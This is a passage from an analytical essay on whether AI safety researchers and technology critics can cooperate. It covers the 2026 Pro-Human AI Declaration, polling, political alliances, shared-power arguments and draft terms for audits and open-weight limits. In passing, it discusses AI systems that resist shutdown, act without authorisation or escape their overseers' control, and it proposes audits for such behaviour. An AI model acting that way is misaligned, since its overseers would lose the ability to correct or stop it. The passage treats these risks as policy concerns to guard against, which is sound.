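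The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of the institute's directors, had noticed that corporate interests came to dominate other conferences because of their size and money. Excluding the industry was a sharp change from 2017, when the institute drew up its earlier principles at Asilomar in California. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all endorsed those principles. The critics' complaint that safety organisations are too close to the companies has less force against this meeting.

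The exclusion applied only to drafting the declaration, not to signing it. The published version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later led Microsoft's AI work, among its most prominent signatories. It lists 908 people and 313 organisations in total.

The text contains 33 principles under five headings. Some come directly from AI safety, such as a working off switch, no systems that resist shutdown, and no superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support. Others are close to what critics want. The signatories oppose AI monopolies and government bailouts, and they want companies to be legally liable for defective products and to have no undue influence over the rules that govern them. Other principles protect children, families, religious practice and personal data. Nguyen reports that 94 per cent of the people at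 the meeting approved even the least popular position, though the institute had chosen these people and they had agreed to come.

None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination or racial bias, the subject of "Gender Shades" and much of AI ethics since. Nor do they mention the low-paid workers who label data or the environmental effects of data centres. Lack of space probably wasn't the reason, since the drafters included principles on AI companions and legal personhood. Perhaps discrimination was too divisive for a meeting that included both progressives and Trump supporters, but the participants haven't published their discussions.

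The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to America's largest union federation, filled part of this gap. It signed the common text but attached its own statement, in which it warned of discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes and called for stronger bargaining rights and protection of workers' civil rights. It also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and stressed the technology's limits. These positions are closer to the critics' than anything in the common text. Other organisations that want to join a coalition without accepting all its priorities could also attach their own statements.

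Some technology critics did sign. Meredith Whittaker, who once compared existential risk from AI to a ghost story, is now on the same list as Bengio and staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bristow and colleagues call people who openly agree with the other side "surprising validators" and think they help to break down the stereotypes. Several organisations that campaign on corporate power also signed, including Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project, TechEquity and the Economic Security Project.

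As of April, most of the best-known AI ethics scholars were missing from the list that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). It didn't include Gebru, Bender, Mitchell or their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major. Also missing were Joy Buolamwini, Alex Hanna and three other prominent scholars of technology and discrimination: Kate Crawford, Safiya Noble and Deborah Raji. The list didn't include the AI Now Institute, DAIR or the Algorithmic Justice League.

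We can't conclude that all of the critics refused to sign. The list of people at the meeting is private, so outsiders don't know which critics Tegmark invited, and some may never have considered signing. But they would have had reasons to refuse. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had called the institute part of a dangerous ideology, the text left out the critics' central subject, and the other signatories included Bannon.

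The institute polled 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February to find out whether they agreed with the principles. Eighty per cent preferred a future in which people stay in charge and companies answer for harm, while 10 per cent preferred fast progress with few rules. The first option won 89 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 73 per cent of Trump's. Sixty-nine per cent of those polled supported a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus, and 9 per cent opposed it.

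The poll's margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, which is high for a sample of 1,004 people. In a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95 per cent margin is at most about 0.98/√*n*, or 3.1 points at this size. A margin of 4.7 points corresponds to a simple random sample of only (0.98/0.047)² ≈ 435 people, presumably because the pollsters had to weight some respondents much more heavily than others. The larger margin hardly matters when one side leads by 70 points.

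The poll's wording is a bigger problem because its first option combined human control with protection for children, privacy and limits on concentrated power, while its second combined speed with light regulation. Someone who cared only about protecting children would have picked the first. The poll therefore shows that the package is popular, but not that voters care about every part of it or would change their vote over it.

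The declaration is a statement of principles and has no legal force. Weingarten wanted to use it to coordinate groups that could put more pressure on lawmakers together than alone. According to Dawn, the institute spent $8 million on an advertising campaign in five states, but as a charity it can't support candidates. It kept the coalition's name for its next event, so at least its own work as organiser continued.

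Those who signed the declaration still disagreed. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, endorsed it, but its president, Merve Hickok, complained in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that the money going to opposing AI camps had polarised the field. She thought policymakers now saw AI safety as something either to embrace or to resist, which made it harder to respond to AI's effects on civil rights.

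### Calls to slow down in 2026

Calls to slow AI development became much louder after the incidents of summer 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. A week after the resignation, the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington for nearly 300 people, where Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other.

Sanders raised the safety researchers' fear that AI could escape human control. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He also complained that the public had almost no say and that company leaders were driven by profit, as technology critics have argued for years. In November 2025 he had wanted to break up companies such as OpenAI so that the technology would benefit ordinary people. He seems to have added loss of control to his older concerns, so at least one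 prominent politician can make both cases in a single speech.

Bannon agreed that company leaders could not have "carte blanche", but his remedies were very different from Sanders's. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to stop the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China, and to expel all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. These plans would be hard to combine, because China would have little reason to trust the United States if it did what Bannon proposed.

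The best-known critics didn't see the new warnings as a reason to join. Gebru still objected to the focus of the debate, and Bender objected to the narrow range of experts the public was hearing from. They had raised similar objections in their reply to the pause letter.

But neither objection supports building AI faster. The moratorium that Torres supports would stop development, and the liability that Gebru wants would probably slow it. Critics object mainly to who is warning about AI and which dangers they warn about, so a joint demand for slower development is possible.

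The calls have had little effect on federal law so far. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, and said companies should police safety themselves. The AI bill that the House scheduled for a vote that week, at the height of the extinction warnings, concerned a present harm. It was meant to protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres.

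### Alliances with people outside both groups

Much of the breadth that organisers advertise comes from people who are neither safety researchers nor technology critics. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders were fighting for the same thing. Nader, who has campaigned against corporate power for decades, has much in common with the critics, but Bannon and Beck are conservative broadcasters who have little in common with them.

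Humans First, an advocacy group that endorsed the declaration, has close links to the populist right. Amy Kremer, its director of conservative coalitions, co-founded Women for Trump, and its senior fellow Joe Allen used to report for Bannon's programme, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. David Sacks, then one of the White House's main AI advisers, called the group "a censorship power play".

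Partners like these bring their own demands. Spitfire News reports that Kremer led a group to the office of Florida's House speaker to demand a bill that would stop children from using companion chatbots without a parent's permission. The bill's opponents include people who reject age checks and digital identity cards for everyone, and critics who worry about surveillance might agree with them. An alliance that makes AI safety more popular on the right can therefore make it less attractive to critics.

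Bannon's proposals on China may be an even bigger obstacle. Timnit Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" coauthors named immigrants who face "digital border walls" among the people AI harms most. A critic who shares that concern would find it hard to campaign with someone who wants to expel scientists because of their nationality, even if both oppose superintelligence.

Churches and unions should not automatically count as critics either. Religious signatories of the declaration could cite its principles on families and faith communities as reasons for signing. Unions share the critics' interest in labour, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's statement is close to the critics' position, but a union's first duty is to its members. SAG-AFTRA, for example, can support a safety law without taking a position on whether AI ethics deserves more attention than the risk of extinction.

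Leaving out these allies, the record of direct cooperation is short, consisting mainly of the Encode Justice letter, the sponsorship of SB 1047, the defence of state laws, and the critics who signed the declaration. Campaigners who work on corporate power were much more willing to join than prominent scholars. This may be because campaigners need votes for a particular law, while scholars who sign a statement also publicly endorse its description of the technology.

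### How much the cases can show

A signature is weak evidence of commitment. Vardi signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with almost all of it, and he also signed the declaration three years later. Signature counts are also unreliable. Pranksters added false names to the pause letter before its official release. In April 2026, the declaration listed several organisations twice, including the French Center for AI Safety, and many of the others were small businesses.

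The safety groups' rejection of the draft federal bill is stronger evidence of commitment than a signature on a joint statement, because they gave up stronger rules on the issue they care about most. There is no clear evidence in any of the six campaigns that critics made a comparable sacrifice for a safety organisation, or that a safety organisation spent its own money on a campaign against discrimination.

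Failed talks usually leave no public record. If Tegmark asked Gebru to help draft the declaration and she declined, neither had to tell anyone. Cooperation may look more successful than it is because we see only the campaigns that launched. Some cooperation may also go unrecorded, since critics and safety researchers could advise the same legislator without announcing it.

The results are just as hard to attribute. Newsom might have signed SB 53 without the coalition's letter, and Republican governors might have defeated the ban on state laws without help from anyone who works on AI. These limits apply to the table, which compares the six campaigns.

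| Campaign | Convener | Main demand | Technology critics | Result | Did cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Six-month pause on training the largest models | Authors of "Stochastic Parrots" publicly objected | Wide attention, no pause | Not with these critics; joint letter with Encode Justice in October 2023 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Scott Wiener and three sponsoring organisations | Safety plans and liability for the costliest models | Economic Security Project Action sponsored it; many unions backed it; scholars' positions unclear | Passed, then vetoed | Yes, Encode and others supported SB 53 |
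| Defence of state AI laws, 2025 | No single convener | Remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws | Their laws were also at risk; they had unions and consumer groups as allies | Senate removed the ban, 99 to 1 | Yes, while the threat continued |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | Little sign of leading AI ethics scholars | 134,015 signatures, no ban | The demand reappeared in the declaration |
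| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 33 principles on control, power, people, liberty and accountability | Whittaker and several campaign groups signed; most leading scholars absent | Broad coalition, no legal force | Partly, through the September assembly |
| Calls to slow down, 2026 | Several; the Future of Life Institute held the assembly | Slower development; Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence | Gebru and Bender objected to the focus of the debate | No federal moratorium | Too early to tell |

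## Survival and freedom as common ground, and the terms joint work would need

Safety researchers want people to survive advanced AI, and technology critics want them to be free from the companies and governments that control it. If the same thing threatens both survival and freedom, the two groups have a reason to cooperate even if they never like each other.

The common ground most often proposed is opposition to unaccountable power. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, who organises support on the left for Humans First, calls worries about jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" and says the disease is "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" who want to gather enormous power in their companies. McCoy thinks people who fear extinction are fighting the same disease from another angle.

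### One source for both dangers

The argument from shared power has four steps:

1. AI harms people only if somebody builds a system, releases it and lets it act or decide.
2. A handful of companies make most of these choices for the most capable systems, and the people who bear the risks have little say.
3. This is true whether the systems are unreliable products or the beginnings of a superintelligence.
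4. Both groups should therefore want to end the companies' power to make such choices alone.

The third step is the attractive one because it lets the two groups set aside their dispute about what AI can do. A critic may object to an incompetent system running a benefits office, and a safety researcher to a very competent one running a laboratory, but both can ask who allowed the system to take on that role.

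Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and argues that the harms critics study could add up to an existential catastrophe. People usually treat those harms and existential risk as separate. In 2023, for example, Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the familiar view that a superintelligent system would cause one abrupt disaster. Under the "accumulative hypothesis", smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

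Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave it too weak to absorb the next shock.

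The links between the harms make them much more likely to occur together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the economy, the political system and the military each have a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in a given decade. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But if an economic breakdown raises the chance of a political one to 50 per cent, and the two together raise the chance of a military one to 50 per cent, the chance of that sequence is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is 25 times as high.

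A thought experiment can show that such a path makes sense, but not that it is likely. Kasirzadeh also concedes that not all social risks have existential implications. A biased hiring program can be a serious injustice without weakening civilisation, and critics may resent having to connect it to extinction before safety researchers take an interest.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, connect freedom to survival more directly. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. A government that relies on workers' taxes needs those workers, but it would have little incentive to represent them if it lived on taxes from AI profits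 instead.

If machines did nearly all the work, people would lose their wages, their power to strike and eventually their political influence. Each loss would make the others harder to reverse, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people would stay comfortable but no longer decide where the economy goes. In the extreme outcome, they couldn't afford land, energy or other basic needs, and humanity could die out. People would lose their freedom first, and might then lose their lives because they had no power left to protect themselves.

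Kulveit and colleagues add that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not prevent this, which clearly concedes a point to critics who think the safety field is too technical. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both scenarios, points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Someone who shares Bender's view of the technology would reject that assumption, so these papers are more likely to persuade critics who already expect AI to become far more capable.

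### Where the argument from power breaks down

People could lose control of an AI system even if power weren't concentrated. Suppose a parliament sets up a public laboratory, publishes its plans and consults everyone affected. Its engineers still have to give the system a goal. If they get the goal slightly wrong and miss the fault in testing, the system could act against them just as a company's system could. A reader who commented on Transformer's article similarly objected that a loss of control, in which an AI acts against its overseers, is not an extension of power concentration. Accountability would still help, since a public laboratory might be under less pressure to ignore a warning, but someone would also have to solve the technical problem.

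Discrimination can happen without advanced AI or a giant company. The programs tested in "Gender Shades" did one narrow task. A small firm could sell a hundred landlords a crude formula for scoring tenants, and those with low scores would suffer. The harm would come from the landlord's power over the tenant, which rules for the largest AI developers wouldn't affect.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a danger that does not require anyone to seek power. In their account, firms hand decisions to AI because their rivals do so and become faster and cheaper, and firms that refuse lose business. Power may then pass to the AI systems themselves instead of to a small group of people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the result of many agents' actions. If this is right, replacing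 greedy executives with kind ones would change little, and breaking up the largest companies could even speed up the process by adding competitors.

The argument from power therefore supports a shared remedy, accountability, better than it supports a shared cause. Accountability can't prevent every loss of control or every biased program, but without it outsiders have trouble finding out about either and can't make anyone stop.

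### Where survival and freedom conflict

Some measures that could make a catastrophe less likely would also give governments or large companies more power over everyone else. Monitoring computing power is one example. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so a government could require data centres to report any customer who uses more than a set amount of computing power. Safety researchers would then know who was building the most powerful systems, but the state would also have records of who computes what, which critics have reason to fear.

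The conflict depends on where the government sets the threshold. Suppose it is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for one training run, and a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. A company with 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days, while a university group with eight chips would need about 99 years. A rule at that level would exempt nearly all researchers.

But the threshold may not stay there. Leicht says in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a training threshold around this size would already be unworkable, partly because developers keep changing how much computing they use to train models and how much they use to run them. If people learn to build dangerous systems with less training, safety researchers will want to lower the threshold or monitor how people use finished models. Either change would put more ordinary users under observation.

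Kasirzadeh argues that when governments increase surveillance, they provoke resistance and respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. A monitoring system meant to prevent a sudden catastrophe could therefore contribute to a gradual one, which gives safety researchers their own reason to worry about surveillance.

Licences tend to favour large firms because much of their cost is fixed. If the tests and legal work for a licence cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05 per cent of it, while one with $10 million spends half. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but a small developer that adapts a powerful model might then escape the rules. Lawmakers could instead pay for small developers' tests with public money, which would protect competition without exempting anybody.

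### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

The campaigners against adulterated food made the same demand for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized". Judges with different philosophies reach one when they agree on who should win a case. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes the same approach for AI policy, provided that the underlying disagreement looks intractable, at least in the time available, and the groups share an urgent practical problem.

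Both conditions probably hold. Eight weeks of structured argument in 2023 barely narrowed the gap between sceptics and people who feared extinction. AI safety researchers and critics of the industry also both want governments to restrain AI companies soon, whether their concern is rogue agents or biased software.

Stix and Maas support their proposal with three historical cases. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, above all in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, and missed a chance to promote responsible development together. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to set common standards for recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists from technical and social fields also united against systems for shooting down ballistic missiles, and helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited them.

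The missile case is the closest to AI because the people involved came from different disciplines and continued to largely agree on concrete policy goals. However, three chosen cases can't show that unity caused the successes, and Stix and Maas don't describe anything like the distrust between safety researchers and critics in either successful case.

An agreement of this kind can also fail because its wording is too vague. Both groups would sign a statement that companies must make their systems safe, then argue about what it meant as soon as a regulator had a budget to spend. Agreeing on one measure also does not help the partners settle their next dispute, because they have no common theory to reason from.

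Agreeing on one measure at a time is still much easier than agreeing on a programme. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports doubts that such different groups could ever choose a single goal, and a suggestion that regular meetings might help them find one. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes building a coalition on a shared fear of concentrated power, even though the groups' reasons for that fear "don't fully overlap".

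### Research problems that both groups need solved

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with bridging problems, research or policy problems that each group needs solved for its own purposes. They leave open whether the communities or their philosophies could or should come together. They identify five opportunities.

The largest shared problem is what a test of an AI system can prove. Both fields doubt benchmarks, and their doubts apply to other tests too. Safety researchers have found that a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal state, may respond to the word "not" in a sentence when it is meant to detect whether the sentence is true. Both groups use tests to put pressure on companies, so both lose leverage if a company can show that the tests are invalid.

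Joint work could also study how safeguards interfere with each other. For instance, researchers have proved that it is harder to make learning both robust and private than to achieve either alone. Somebody has to decide which protection to give up and who will bear the harm.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers across the two fields that discuss the collective safety of many AI systems in a way that engages with the other field. Yet research on this subject would serve both groups. If a hundred employers use hiring programs built on one model, all of them may reject an applicant whom the model misjudges, and a single fault in a model used by a hundred power stations could disable them all.

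The remaining opportunities are open-weight models and public oversight of the race between developers. Public oversight comes up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields. Among ethics papers, it comes up in one of the 21 that bridge the fields and seven of the 26 that confront the safety field. These numbers are small, and a language model did the coding, but they suggest that safety researchers who want help with oversight may find it among ethics researchers who confront their field.

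Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that test for jailbreaks and unfair treatment together. In an invented example, a new filter raises the share of jailbreaks a model resists from 80 to 95 per cent, but also makes it refuse 20 per cent of harmless questions from speakers of a minority dialect, compared with 5 per cent from everyone else. The model would do better on a safety benchmark and worse on a fairness benchmark. A joint benchmark should set separate minimum scores for safety and fairness, because a developer could raise an average score at one group's expense.

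They also want joint conference tracks and workshops where technical and social scientists must write together and mixed panels review the results. Requiring co-authorship may produce some token co-authors. Mixed panels seem more useful, since a safety researcher would have to convince someone who knows the literature on discrimination.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the main attempt to provide such a venue. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Roytburg and Miller praise the association but point out that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in different tracks. A good measure of its progress would be the share of its papers co-written by people from both fields.

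### A likely agreement: audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

Safety researchers want outsiders to find dangerous abilities before a company releases a model, and they want to learn from accidents such as the Hugging Face hack. Critics have relied on audits since "Gender Shades", and often have to test products without the company's help. Both groups also know of employees who got into trouble, or feared it, for raising concerns inside AI companies. Leicht calls transparency and whistleblower protection "low-hanging fruit". A joint draft might contain these terms:

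1. A public body chooses the auditor and sets the fee, and the developer pays it.
2. The auditor tests for dangerous abilities, for resistance to human control, and for differences in error rates between groups of people. Each kind of test has its own budget.
3. Developers report serious incidents to the public body within 72 hours. These include an AI system that acts without authorisation and a pattern of discriminatory decisions.
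4. Employees and contractors, including people who label data, may take problems to the public body, and no contract may forbid this.
5. The public body publishes its findings, except for details that would help an attacker, and may order a developer to withdraw a system.

The budgets are separate because the tests differ greatly in cost, and tests for rare dangers could easily use up a shared budget. An auditor could find a gap as large as the one in "Gender Shades" with about a hundred photographs from each group. But if an AI system attempts something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, the auditor needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

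The agreement would probably break down if lawmakers offered to keep the tests for dangerous abilities and drop the tests for discrimination. The partners should decide before the campaign starts whether either could accept such an offer. They may also disagree about who should do the audits, since many people who know how to test for dangerous abilities have worked for AI companies or take money from the same funders as the safety field. Companies will also try to apply the exception for secret details more broadly than intended.

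### An unlikely agreement: limits on open-weight models

Safety researchers want limits on the most capable open-weight models, partly because users can remove the safeguards. Many critics oppose such limits because an open model lets people study and adapt a system without a company's permission. One paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite argues that open models protect users when a company changes its strategy, and another warns that access to knowledge may be "colonial" if it costs too much.

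Critics aren't united on this. Some may favour limits on image generators, for example, because people use them to make sexual deepfakes of women. A compromise might look like this:

1. Developers may publish any model unless independent tests find that it gives substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or attacks on infrastructure, beyond what people can already get elsewhere.
2. If a model fails those tests, outside researchers, including critics of the developer, can study it in full at a public computing centre.
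3. The limit expires after two years unless the legislature renews it.

The groups would probably disagree first about who bears the burden of proof. A safety researcher may want developers to show that a model is safe to publish, while a critic may want the government to show that it's unsafe. A public computing centre wouldn't satisfy a small firm that wants to build its own product, or a researcher in a country without one.

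This reflects a disagreement about which mistakes people can undo. Safety researchers will say that a government can lift a ban but nobody can take back a published model. Critics can reply that market power is also hard to undo, because by the time the limit expires, two or three companies may have most of the customers and enough political influence to get it renewed.

Joint research could narrow the dispute by measuring how much an open model adds to an attacker's abilities. The groups could also study staged release, in which a developer shares a model with a few researchers before releasing it to everyone. But they can't determine by measurement how much corporate power to accept in return for a given reduction in risk. They would do better to leave open models out of a joint campaign and let each partner lobby on them as it likes.

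### Working terms

Any joint campaign would need rules for the partners as well as a text for lawmakers. Nobody has tested the rules below on safety researchers and technology critics, so the evidence for even the better-supported ones comes from comparisons with other movements or from single cases.

| Term | Draft rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow written goal | The partners name one measure, and list the changes that would end their support for it | Mainly evidence: loose alliances need less common ideology than close ones |
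| Disclosed funding | Each partner publishes who pays for its part of the campaign | Mixed: funding clearly causes suspicion, but disclosure may not cure it |
| Company participation | AI companies and people on their payroll may give evidence, but may not fund, draft or vote | Mainly judgment |
| Shared credit | Joint documents list the partners alphabetically, and both groups speak to the press | Mainly judgment: rivals for attention have reason to fight over credit |
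| Freedom to dissent | Partners may publish their own statements and criticise each other on other subjects | Some evidence: the AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached its own statement to the Pro-Human AI Declaration |
| Agreed exit | A partner gives 30 days' notice before leaving, and the campaign ends on a set date unless the partners renew it | Some evidence: the BlueGreen Alliance survived the Laborers' departure |

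The rule on companies would cause the most trouble, because it would keep safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic from voting, although some of them know the dangers best. It would also apply to Kasirzadeh, who works at both Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University. A weaker rule that only required people to declare their employer would let more experts vote, but critics would have less reason to trust the result. The stricter rule seems better for a first campaign, since the companies can still give evidence and already have lobbyists.

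An exit rule can make joining safer, even though it may sound like an invitation to leave. In the earlier example of two groups deciding whether to cooperate, each needed to be 50 per cent confident that its partner would stay. If fair notice raised the deserted group's payoff from −2 to 0, 33 per cent confidence would be enough.

### Would a coalition forget about catastrophe?

Leicht objects that a popular movement would lose sight of the risks that safety researchers care about most. He argues that a movement needs simple, stable demands, while useful safety policies keep changing with the technology. A movement also needs visible results. Campaigners for safer roads can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. He therefore expects more popular causes, such as fighting discrimination, protecting the environment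 or opposing technology companies, to take over the movement.

He also thinks a movement would damage the support that safety policies already have. Senators took the opposition to the ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025 seriously because it looked genuine. If safety funders had organised that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. Protesters' mistakes would also discredit uninvolved experts.

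McCoy answers in Transformer that Congress will pass laws on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape them. If the safety community stays out of ordinary politics, "its concerns will be left out". Safety researchers also have little reason so far to fear that joint work will dilute their demands. The Pro-Human AI Declaration kept the off switch and the conditions on superintelligence but left out discrimination. However, a safety organisation convened that coalition, and one led by critics might have done the reverse.

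Leicht's objection applies much less to a campaign for a single law, because a coalition with one written goal and an end date would have little opportunity to move away from its purpose. He himself proposes narrow organisations that speak for particular groups, such as young people or artists, as an alternative, and praises Encode as an example.

Leicht's other advice, from October 2025, is a more serious challenge. He urged safety advocates to make a deal with the "tech right", the pro-technology faction in the Trump administration's coalition, on much the same terms as the draft federal bill that safety organisations rejected. If the federal rules were strong enough, a safety organisation that cared only about catastrophe might reasonably prefer such a deal to a campaign with critics, but it would have trouble finding partners among the critics afterwards.

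### Would cooperation make the companies look respectable?

Critics have the opposite worry, that working with people close to the industry would give the industry credibility and gain critics little in return. Chen cites a precedent from the 1940s, when the Truman administration promoted racial equality as a right to safety from "lawless violence". The political scientist Naomi Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence by the police seem more legitimate. Reformers improved procedures while the prison system grew. Chen fears that critics who campaign for "safe AI" will likewise win audits and reporting rules, but lose the chance to challenge the surveillance and the weakening of workers that make AI profitable.

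The comparison is only one case, and nobody knows what Black Americans would have won under a different slogan. But the audit proposal does carry the risk, because a company that passed an audit would advertise it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that bridging can sometimes weaken meaningful regulation, and that open confrontation may then be more useful.

Critics also take a risk if they refuse to cooperate, because safety researchers and companies will probably write the audit rules without them and may leave out tests for discrimination. Under the working terms, critics could keep demanding more than the joint text contains and wouldn't have to campaign under the word "safety".

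Whether critics should join depends on how much power a law would give to people outside the companies. They could judge it by what a regulator could have done under it after "Gender Shades". If the regulator could have taken the face-analysis programs off the market until the error rates were similar for everyone, the law would be worth an awkward alliance. If the makers would only have had to file a report, the critics would be right to refuse.
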